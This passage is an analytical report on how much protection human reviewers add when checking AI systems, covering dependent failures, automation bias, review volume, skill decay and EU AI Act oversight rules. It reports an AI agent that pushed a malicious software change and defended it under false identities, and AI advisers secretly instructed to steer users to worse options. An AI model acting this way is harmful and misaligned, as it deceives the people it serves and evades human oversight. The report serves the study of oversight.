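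These conditions suggest giving people different tasks for the two kinds of action. If an agent asked for approval only before irreversible actions, its owner would see about eight prompts per 1,000 actions at Anthropic's rate. Some users already work roughly this way. The Nuro engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted, and the manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live systems, after weighing how catastrophic a mistake would be. Fewer prompts make careful reading feasible, but Yan's experiment with filtered prompts suggests that they are not enough to make people read carefully.

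The owner of an agent that runs overnight could earn credit for reducing risk from harm they can still undo in the morning, provided the company has measured how often they find such harm. For irreversible actions, the owner can earn credit only if the agent waits for their answer. If it acts while they are asleep, their risk reduction factor is one, meaning they do not reduce the risk, and the model, its permissions and any automatic checks have to provide all the protection.

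## Whether the person fails independently of the model

A reviewer who is present, alert and able to refuse still adds little protection if they tend to miss the errors that other safeguards miss. For two safeguards A and B, the probability that both miss is

*P*(A and B miss) = *P*(A misses) × *P*(B misses, given that A has missed)

Engineers who multiply the two miss rates use B's ordinary miss rate as the last term, which is correct only if B does no worse when A has failed. In the fuel tank example, this is wrong if the operator and the shut-off both rely on the same level gauge.

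The same mistake is easy to make when a person checks a model. Suppose that a model gives a wrong dose in one answer out of 100, and that a hospital's pharmacists missed 10% of the errors in a test where the hospital had altered doses at random. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a wrong dose will get through in one answer out of 1,000. But the model's errors are not random. If the model typically gives a dose that would be right for a slightly different patient, and pharmacists miss half of those errors, a wrong dose gets through in one answer out of 200.

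A model's errors can be harder to spot than planted ones because the reviewer often sees only the model's account. If an agent misreads a contract clause and then summarizes the contract, the summary will fit the misreading. Models also learn from human writing, so they can repeat mistakes that their readers already believe.

Training can make a person more likely to fail where the model fails. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which developers reward a model according to how likely an evaluator thinks its answer is to be right. Mistakes lower the model's reward only when the evaluator notices them, so the errors that remain after training will tend to be the ones people miss.

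### Five levels of dependence

Nuclear plant analysts faced this problem decades ago, because two people in one control room often make the same mistake. Their standard handbook is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983. An analyst using THERP picks one of five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the second safeguard's miss rate once the first has missed. In the table, *N* is the second safeguard's miss rate by itself.

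| Dependence | Miss rate after the first safeguard has missed | Result if *N* is 0.1 | Highest possible risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | no limit |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 7 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula for high dependence in effect assumes that the second safeguard repeats the first one's failure half of the time and otherwise works as it would alone. At moderate dependence it repeats the failure one time in seven, and at low dependence one time in 20. The last column gives the result when *N* is zero. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake when working alone cannot provide a factor above two at high dependence. At moderate dependence, the same reviewer cannot reach the factor of ten that plant operators usually get. At low dependence, a reviewer would need to miss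 no more than about 5% when working alone to reach ten.

Swain and Guttmann chose these constants by judgement, with plant staff in mind, so the formulas are a rough scale for people who check AI. Analysts choose the level of dependence partly from how close together the two tasks are in time and place and how much the people doing them have in common.

### What testers caught after the classifier had missed

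Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts makes it possible to measure dependence instead of guessing it, because 1,053 testers and an automatic classifier judged the same dangerous commands. The counts that Anthropic published are enough to fill in the whole table, some of it by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
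| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers missed 86.4% of all commands, but 94.8% (110 of 116) of those the classifier had let through. With *N* at 0.864, THERP's formulas give miss rates of 87.1% for low dependence, 88.3% for moderate, 93.2% for high and 100% for complete. The observed 94.8% falls between high and complete dependence.

The classifier and a person together missed 110 of 1,053 commands, a risk reduction factor of 9.6. The classifier alone reached 9.1, so adding a person raised the factor by about 5%. If the person had failed independently of the classifier, multiplying their separate miss rates would have given 10.5, an increase of 16%.

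The gap between 9.6 and 10.5 is small only because the testers caught so little that dependence could barely lower the factor. Dependence would matter far more with a better reviewer. If the reviewer missed only 10% of dangerous commands when working alone, the classifier and reviewer together would have a factor of 91 with independent failures, 40 at moderate dependence and 17 at high dependence. At high dependence, a company that multiplied the miss rates would overstate its protection more than fivefold.

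The measurement rests on the six commands, out of 116, that the testers refused. If the testers had been independent of the classifier, they would have been expected to refuse about 16, and they would have refused six or fewer by chance less than 1% of the time. Some dependence is therefore very likely, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the testers' miss rate on those 116 commands is about 89% to 98%, which ranges from just above moderate dependence to nearly complete dependence. Over that interval, the pair's factor would be between about 9.3 and 10.2.

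The testers and the classifier also probably did not influence one another, since they judged the commands separately. Some commands may have been harder for both to recognise as dangerous. Suppose that one command in ten was obscure, and that the classifier missed 92% of those and testers 97%, while on the others the classifier missed 2% and testers 85%. Even if the two judged independently within each group, about 110 of the 1,053 commands would still get past both, as in the experiment.

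The reason doesn't affect the size of the credit, because a person who fails on the hard commands can't help when the classifier fails on them. But it does matter for what the company does next. If the difficulty lies in the commands, clearer prompts may help, as they did in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and a set with more or fewer obscure commands would give a different level of dependence.

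### Seeing the model's answer first

Most people who review AI output have already seen the model's answer, so it can influence their judgment, in addition to both finding the same cases hard. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) proposes a theory of how this happens when safety engineers use AI to list the ways a product could hurt someone. In this theory, the AI's list influences what engineers count as a hazard. They spend their time checking what is on the list instead of looking for what is missing, and they doubt themselves when they think of a hazard the AI left out. Managers who have seen the AI finish a draft in minutes also give them less time.

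Siddique represents each effect as a fraction by which the engineer's own ability shrinks, and the fractions multiply:

*q*′ = *α* × *β* × *η* × *γ* × *q*

Here *q* is the share of hazards that engineers would find alone, and *q*′ is the share they still find after the effects of framing (*α*), skewed attention (*β*), self-doubt (*η*) and lost time (*γ*). Each factor is a fraction, and a value of one means no effect. Siddique estimates that engineers reviewing AI output spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking it, which leaves 30% to 40% for their own search.

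Siddique then derives limits on the quality of the finished analysis for four ways of dividing the work. They differ in when the engineer sees the AI's ideas:

| Way of working | Effects that remain |
|---|---|
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | Framing, attention, self-doubt, lost time |
| Both work separately, then a lead analyst merges the results | Lost time |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI only formats and cross-references | None on the analysis, if the tasks stay separate |
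| Engineer works first, then AI looks for gaps | Self-doubt, lost time |

An example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose that the AI finds 60% of the hazards, the engineer would find 70% alone, and *β* is 0.35, in line with Siddique's estimate. The other three fractions are 0.8, for illustration only. An engineer who reviews the AI's draft will find about one in eight of the hazards that the AI missed, and the analysis will lack 35% of all hazards. If the two work separately and only the fraction for lost time still applies, the engineer finds 56% of what the AI missed, and the analysis lacks about 18%. The engineer's risk reduction factor is 1.1 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

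This is a theory, and Siddique estimated *β* from research on automation in general. Working separately also removes only the AI's influence, so the 18% is optimistic if the AI and the engineer find the same hazards difficult. Siddique gives the example of a robot that helps elderly people at home. An AI that learned from general robotics literature might list collisions and mechanical failures but overlook how someone with dementia would behave around the robot. An engineer who has worked only in factories could easily overlook the same thing without seeing the AI's list.

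### Checking answers to hard questions

Recchia and colleagues tested whether simple procedures help people judge a model that knows more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight. In their first experiment, they gave 192 people recruited online questions that had two possible answers and required specialist knowledge. The model, a version of GPT-4, was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They stated how likely each answer was before and after talking to the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

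Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a gain of 12 percentage points on the questions it got wrong, for example, would be cancelled out if people did four points worse on the others. A company that cares much more about missed errors than false alarms might still want people to read both sides.

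In the second experiment, people read long answers from the model and looked for evidence online. One group also had research guidance from the same model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. The dermatologists who trusted wrong answers because a source seemed to support them made a similar mistake. Someone who starts from a claim and searches for it will often find something that agrees with it, so time spent checking is poor evidence that a check is independent.

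Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful study, in which people talking to a model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly than those who stopped after one. This suggests that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This could beat the model because they were able to answer some questions it got wrong, and this advantage shrinks as models become more accurate.

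A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI, however, the combination tended to beat both. The credit given to a human reviewer therefore depends on what they know that the model doesn't, and upgrading the model may reduce that credit even if the staff stay the same.

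### Following a coin flip

Judgement calls are harder to study because there is no right answer to count misses against. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) avoids this problem by choosing the AI's opinion at random. The study asked 50 professionals who estimate causes and effects from data to spend about an hour with Claude Code, analysing whether an advice programme helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They had to make four technical choices and then recommend expanding or ending the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost.

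For each choice, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts did not know that its view had been assigned. On the four technical choices, they went with the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant that the agent had no effect. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other.

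The coin's direct effect on the final recommendation was 17 points, which could be chance. But the coin flips together predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. This suggests that someone who steers the intermediate steps can steer much of the conclusion.

The agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

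The 86% is not a miss rate, because neither option was wrong and an analyst loses nothing by accepting a reasonable suggestion. The researchers had also told the agent to favor one side, used a single task with invented data, and registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Still, when the researchers ran an agent without an assigned view, it also favored particular options, choosing the same five in 91% of runs.

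This matters for companies that count a second analyst as a second layer. Suppose two analysts work separately, each with an agent that favours the same option, and each follows the agent 86% of the time. They will agree on about 76% of their choices, even if their own opinions would have been no better than coin flips. A manager might take this agreement as confirmation, although most of it came from the agent.

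Using the agent still improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, puts the share of analyses with serious flaws at 55% without AI and 6% with it, and the median time at 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The company would be right to give its analysts the agent, but it should not then count them as an independent check on the agent's choices.

Asking the analysts how much the AI agent influenced them would not reveal much either. After the task, 52% of them rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. In their written reasons, 77% repeated an argument the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The Transmitter describes a much older experiment with a similar result, in which researchers showed people false asking prices for houses. Estate agents were swayed as much as students, but the students admitted it and most of the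 estate agents did not.

People also follow advice that is deliberately bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people an AI adviser for everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and more than three-quarters of the participants still called them helpful.

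Expertise may protect people better against bad work than against one-sided advice. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who did the same data-science test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, but they finished less. In the coin-flip trial, neither experience nor education reliably weakened the agent's influence, perhaps because an expert who examines a defensible choice finds nothing wrong with it.

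### A maintainer who refused

People can also stop an agent that is trying to persuade them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents solve cybersecurity challenges. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, proposed a harmful change to open-source software that people use. When someone objected, the agent defended the change in public under false identities. The maintainer, who decides what goes into the software, rejected the change.

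The maintainer also had information that did not come from the agent. A computer science student with no part in the test had found the change and posted a warning. The maintainer could also read the code and, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), confirmed that it was malicious. Someone who only counted opinions would have seen two users vouching for the change and one objecting, without knowing that a single agent controlled both supporting accounts.

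The student nearly gave way. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent's replies made the student wonder whether the accusation was unfair, the self-doubt that Siddique describes. According to SC Media, the student then ran the code in an isolated environment, which showed what it did regardless of what anyone had written about it, and used Claude, a chatbot made by the same company as the agent's model, to help evaluate it. This confirmed the original suspicion. A second model from the same company could easily have shared a blind spot with the first, but this one was not trying to get the code accepted, and the student also had the result of running it.

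One refusal is very weak evidence of how often people would refuse. By the arithmetic used for driver tests, a single success supports only a catch rate of at least 5%. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The most independent person involved was there by chance, looking for projects to improve a CV. A software project could not claim a credit for such a person, but it could appoint a reviewer who runs every proposed change in isolation before reading its explanation.

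## How volume and long use change what a reviewer is worth

A company can keep the same risk reduction factor and still cause more harm as its agents do more work. Suppose that a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, that one action in 200 is dangerous, and that five reviewers check every action before it takes effect. Each reviewer has 400 actions a day and a little over a minute for each. If they catch 90% of the dangerous ones, one goes ahead each day. All of these figures are assumptions. In general, the number of dangerous actions that go ahead is

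*H* = *N* × *d* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of actions, *d* is the share that are dangerous and *c* is the catch rate. Now the company runs ten times as many agents with the same five reviewers, who have seven seconds for each action:

| | Dangerous actions a day | Catch rate (assumed) | Go ahead each day | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 actions | 10 | 90% | 1 | 10 |
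| 20,000 actions, reviewers as good as before | 100 | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 20,000 actions, reviewers skim everything | 100 | 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 20,000 actions, reviewers read one in ten | 100 | 9% | 91 | 1.1 |

In the last row, the reviewers check 2,000 actions as carefully as ever and approve the rest unread, so they still stop nine dangerous actions a day. Once any reviewers with a fixed amount of time can't keep up, the number of errors they stop stays constant as volume grows, and their factor falls towards one.

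To get back to one dangerous action a day slipping past review, the reviewers would have to catch 99% of dangerous actions, or the agents would have to become ten times less likely to attempt them. Making the agents safer is more realistic, but people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the harm would probably fall by less than a factor of ten. A credit for review should therefore specify the volume of actions it covers.

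### How much there is to review

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Someone who can spare a tenth of the week would read a fifth of that output, which limits their risk reduction factor to 1.25 if errors are spread evenly. Checking takes longer than reading, so the real limit is lower.

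Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which includes building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring their progress. Its share rose from 10% to 22%, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. This share is a weak measure of how much checking people do, because building a dashboard counts as meta-work even if the engineer reads no output.

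The Korean summary also reports that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) instead gives the 80% as a share of delays. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) also reads the study as finding that agents wait more than they work, and notes that it does not discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. A waiting agent does no harm, but a manager who sees idle agents has a reason to let them continue without an answer, which turns the reviewer into a supervisor.

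Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its main codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would now need eight hours to review eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic cautions that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read the code whether or not it was worth writing. Amplifying's *Claude Code* (2026) quotes a later figure from Anthropic's stock market filing, which puts average daily code volume per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 average. The two figures may not be comparable, because a few very heavy users could raise an average without changing what a typical engineer does.

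Other companies show the same strain on a smaller scale. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, studied more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more proposed changes, the changes were 154% larger, and review time rose 91%. Together, the first two figures suggest that these teams merged about five times as much code. Even if reviewers spent 91% more time reading each change, they had about a quarter less time per line.

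Hyrax (2026), a website on software development, reports Faros AI's 2026 data from 22,000 developers, in which median time in review rose 441.5% and the number of changes merged without review rose 31.3%. Production incidents per change rose 243%. The time in review may include days spent in a queue, and larger or riskier changes could explain some of the increase in incidents. The rise in unreviewed changes is less ambiguous, because people can't catch errors in changes they never look at.

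Some of the extra code may never reach users. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of more than 100,000 developers, in which autonomous agents produced 741% more code but software releases rose only 20%. Hyrax attributes the gap to review. If that is right, reviewers slowed releases but were still doing their job, because unreleased code can't hurt anyone. But the gap would also appear if agents wrote a lot of code that nobody needed.

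Most individuals don't yet supervise many agents at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of users run one or two at a time, and that even people who run more than three spend about 80% of their time with a single agent. One explanation it suggests is that people reach the limit of their attention at about two agents.

### Limits on alarms

Control rooms had this problem long before AI agents, and engineers responded by limiting how many alarms one operator should receive. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the limits recommended by EEMUA, an association of engineering equipment users, with what plants actually had:

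| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

The recommended average is one alarm every ten minutes. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives 12 an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, a figure based largely on the experience of the companies that helped write the standards. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* uses the term "alarm flood" for a rate too high to manage, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

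Operators who receive too many alarms stop responding to them. In 1998, explosions at a gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to the Energy Institute, the operators had routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. Some plants still credit operators with the usual miss rate even when alarms exceed the manageable maximum.

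The limit of 12 alarms an hour doesn't transfer directly to AI review, because an operator has to diagnose a fault and act on it after each alarm, while many approval prompts need only a glance. The reviewers in the example handle 50 actions an hour even before the volume rises. A company would have to find its own limit by measuring how the catch rate changes with the load.

The remedy for alarm overload does transfer to AI oversight. When operators have too many alarms, engineers remove some. At one petrochemical plant, nine alarms produced 85% of the alarm activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms, changed another 15%, and cut the average alarm rate by 26%. HSE also expects companies to classify any alarm they credit with preventing a major accident as a "highly managed alarm", with extra documentation, training and testing. An AI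 deployer could likewise separate the few approvals it relies on for safety from the many that only keep the user informed.

### One error, many users

Car makers rate controllability for one hazardous event at a time, such as a steering failure that one driver has to handle. The same defect may be present in every car of that model, but it usually appears in different cars on different days, which gives the maker time to recall the rest. A fault in a popular AI model can reach many people at once. In one study of coding sessions alone, Anthropic used data from about 235,000 people.

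Suppose an updated chatbot starts giving the wrong dose for a common children's medicine, 10,000 parents ask about it in a day, and 90% of them notice the error. On the automotive scale, these parents would qualify for class C2 and its tenfold credit, yet 1,000 of them would act on the wrong dose. The ASIL does not depend on how many people a single fault reaches on the same day.

The average catch rate also doesn't show whether users miss the same errors. Suppose that 1,000 people each read the same ten wrong answers and catch 90% of them. If each answer fools a random tenth of the readers, it harms about 100 people, and the other 900 can see the error. If everyone catches nine of the answers but nobody catches the tenth, the catch rate is still 90%, but one error harms all 1,000 people and nobody reports it.

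Large numbers of users can also help a provider find errors quickly. If only one user in 100 notices that an answer gives the wrong dose and reports it, the first report arrives after about 100 users on average. For a question that 10,000 people ask each day, that takes about a quarter of an hour. The provider can then correct the answer for everyone, but if the correction takes a day, another 10,000 people will have read the wrong dose. Any credit would go to the provider's staff for handling reports quickly, and it would not cover errors that no user notices.

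### Losing the skill to check

Long use of AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them the abnormal situations, which demand the most skill. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes Bainbridge's worry that systems monitored by former manual operators were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

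Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents need less correction, people have fewer occasions to look for evidence and think a problem through. They lose track of what the agent is doing, then have to step in at the rare moments when they most need to understand it. If the developer also trains the model on users' approvals, tired users may teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

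The evidence they cite is suggestive but mostly indirect. In one study, developers felt distant from code they had to review, trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In another, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity. Neither study measures how many errors people can find unaided before and after long use of AI, which is what matters for a credit.

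The closest measurement comes from a study of colonoscopies, cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their hospitals introduced AI to help spot growths that can become cancerous. The share of examinations in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Assuming 40% of the patients had one, the doctors' catch rate fell from 71% to 56% and their risk reduction factor from 3.4 to 2.3. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could explain part of the fall.

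Long experience may not protect people from losing skills they don't practice. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan also cite, recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did.

Gan and Gan model why an organisation might let these skills decline even if it sees the loss coming. When an automated checker is good, extra human skill prevents few additional errors, so the organisation stops paying for practice. Their numerical example compares two checkers:

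| | Less informative checker | More informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while it works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

On these figures, the organisation's decision is reasonable on average, because the better checker lets fewer errors through overall unless it is unavailable more than about 19% of the time. But if the organisation claims that its staff can take over during a failure, that claim supports a risk reduction of a factor of about 1.3. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would help, increasing the share of errors staff catch from 21.5% to 50.6%.

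Retraining people after the checker fails takes too long to protect the first decisions. If training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose 10% of their skill in each period, the organisation has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill it needs. American regulators therefore require practice in advance. A reactor operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

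A company could set a similar minimum for people who check AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent acts. That explains why agents are harder to check, but people may still learn to check them well. The skill needed to check code may also differ from the skill needed to write it.

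Bainbridge's concern about later generations may be harder to answer. The junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. One employee told Anthropic that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. That employee can still draw on years of practice, but someone who starts now may never get that practice.

### Samples that need not grow

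A company can reply that auditors can check a random sample instead of reading everything. The sample needed to estimate an error rate hardly depends on the total volume. If 1% of actions are faulty, an auditor who examines 300 random actions a day and recognises every fault has a 95% chance of finding at least one. That holds whether the agents took 20,000 actions or two million.

A fixed sample can detect the same error rate at any volume, but the number of errors grows with the volume. An error rate of 1% means 200 faulty actions in 20,000, and 20,000 in two million. A fixed sample also works poorly for rare faults. If one action in 100,000 is disastrous, an auditor who checks 300 actions a day will take about 333 days on average to find one, and agents taking 20,000 actions a day will have caused about 67 disasters by then.

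Sampling works when the same fault recurs often, the agent cannot predict which actions the auditor will examine, and the company can stop the fault and undo most of the damage. For example, it suits a model that regularly puts invoices in the wrong account. Sampling is almost useless for blocking individual dangerous actions, because checking 300 actions out of 20,000 can stop at most 1.5% of them.

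Irreversible actions need a different rule. Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the amount of review a change needs depends almost entirely on its "blast radius", the damage it could do. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. At that rate, 20,000 actions a day would include 160 irreversible ones, and five reviewers could check them all at four an hour each. At 200,000 actions a day, each reviewer would have to check 40 an hour, and the company would have to hire more reviewers or give its agents fewer irreversible things to do.

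Automated review can grow with the volume of code. According to Osmani, GitHub says that more than one in five reviews on its platform now involves an agent. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website, a 1.5-fold reduction in bugs that had got past its engineers. That result may not carry over now that Claude writes most of the code, because a reviewer built on the same model may share the author's blind spots.

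Audits can also keep people in practice, provided the auditors work out what the agent should have done before they look at what it did. Each case then takes much longer, so the same staff would audit far fewer than 300 a day.

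## How laws, standards and safety cases already count human review

Lawmakers, regulators and AI developers already rely on human review when they decide how much to require of an AI system. In Europe and the United States, some software is exempt from the strictest rules because a person makes the final decision. Google DeepMind relied on staff oversight when it argued that one of its models could not cause severe harm. Few of these arrangements depend on how often the person catches an error.

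### Exemptions under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, listed in the law's Annex I. The others, in Annex III, are for uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit, education, policing and border control. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that meets any one of four conditions:

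| What the system is intended to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sort school applications by the grade applied for |
| Improve the result of work a person has finished | Flag contradictions in a completed decision |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it | Spot inconsistencies in a teacher's grading |
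| Prepare for an assessment | Find the legal provisions that bear on a benefits claim |

The exemption from high-risk classification is for AI systems that have little influence on the outcome. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats human involvement only as evidence that the AI's task is minor, so a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring a person to take part. For example, software that recommends whether to grant a visa remains high-risk even if a skilled officer approves every recommendation.

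Review counts directly only in the third condition. The European Commission describes proper review as meaningful and comprehensive, and expects the reviewer to consider the AI's result together with everything that went into the original assessment. The system should flag and explain the discrepancies it finds. The provider doesn't have to show that reviewers meet this description. Providers assess for themselves whether their systems meet a condition before putting them on the market.

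An exempt system also does not have to meet the Act's requirement for effective human oversight. That is reasonable if the system has as little influence as the provider believes, but preparatory work can influence a decision, as the coin-flip experiment with data analysts suggested. The Commission's visa example limits this risk by allowing software to file documents and mark exact duplicates, but not to hide documents or label them more or less useful. But searching also counts as preparatory, and an officer cannot consider a document that the search missed. A provider could measure a system's influence by giving staff different versions of its output and comparing their decisions.

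Two exclusions make much of the exemption unavailable to general-purpose AI. An Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate their characteristics or predict their behaviour. This would cover most tools that score job applicants. Providers also have to assess linked components together, so an agent cannot qualify for the exemption just because each of its steps looks procedural. The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, and the final wording may differ.

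### A duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to design systems that remain high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, oversight is aimed particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. The law thus puts safe design before oversight, much as medical device makers do when ranking their safeguards.

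The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and a provider can still count human review when judging whether it is. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects four in 100 qualified applicants, and the provider expects recruiters to correct half of those mistakes. It might judge the remaining two in 100 acceptable. The provider has to document its assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, but Article 14 does not prescribe a catch rate or a method for showing that recruiters correct half of the mistakes.

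The Act specifies a number of reviewers for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If one person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, the risk reduction factor is 3.3. Two such people who fail independently would confirm 9%, a factor of 11. But both will probably compare the same two photographs, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Under the formula nuclear analysts use for high dependence, the pair would confirm 19.5%, a factor of about five.

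These duties do not apply yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Article 14 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* sets out.

Legislators delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. Companies that follow the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the law, so the standards could largely determine what counts as effective oversight.

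### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that the duty belongs with providers, who control the system's design, because the bias also depends on the overseer and their employer. For example, a hospital that gives a nurse too many patients can undo any awareness the provider's warnings created.

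Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence, but the awareness duty falls only on providers. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act's criteria for high-risk systems don't include whether a system's design encourages automation bias. A program that states every answer with the same confidence is therefore classified the same way as one that indicates when it is uncertain.

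They expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. To show that an overseer was biased, an authority would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided, and many decisions have no single right answer. This objection is strong for judgements such as which of two good applicants to interview, but weaker for errors that people can verify, because a company can plant an invented qualification in a summary and see whether recruiters notice.

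Even full compliance might achieve little, since awareness is only a step towards catching errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the coming standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and ask whether the law should regulate automation bias as a risk in its own right.

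The European Union used to require providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. It now requires them only to take measures that support this understanding, because the stricter duty burdened small companies in particular. The separate rule on the competence of people who oversee high-risk systems still applies.

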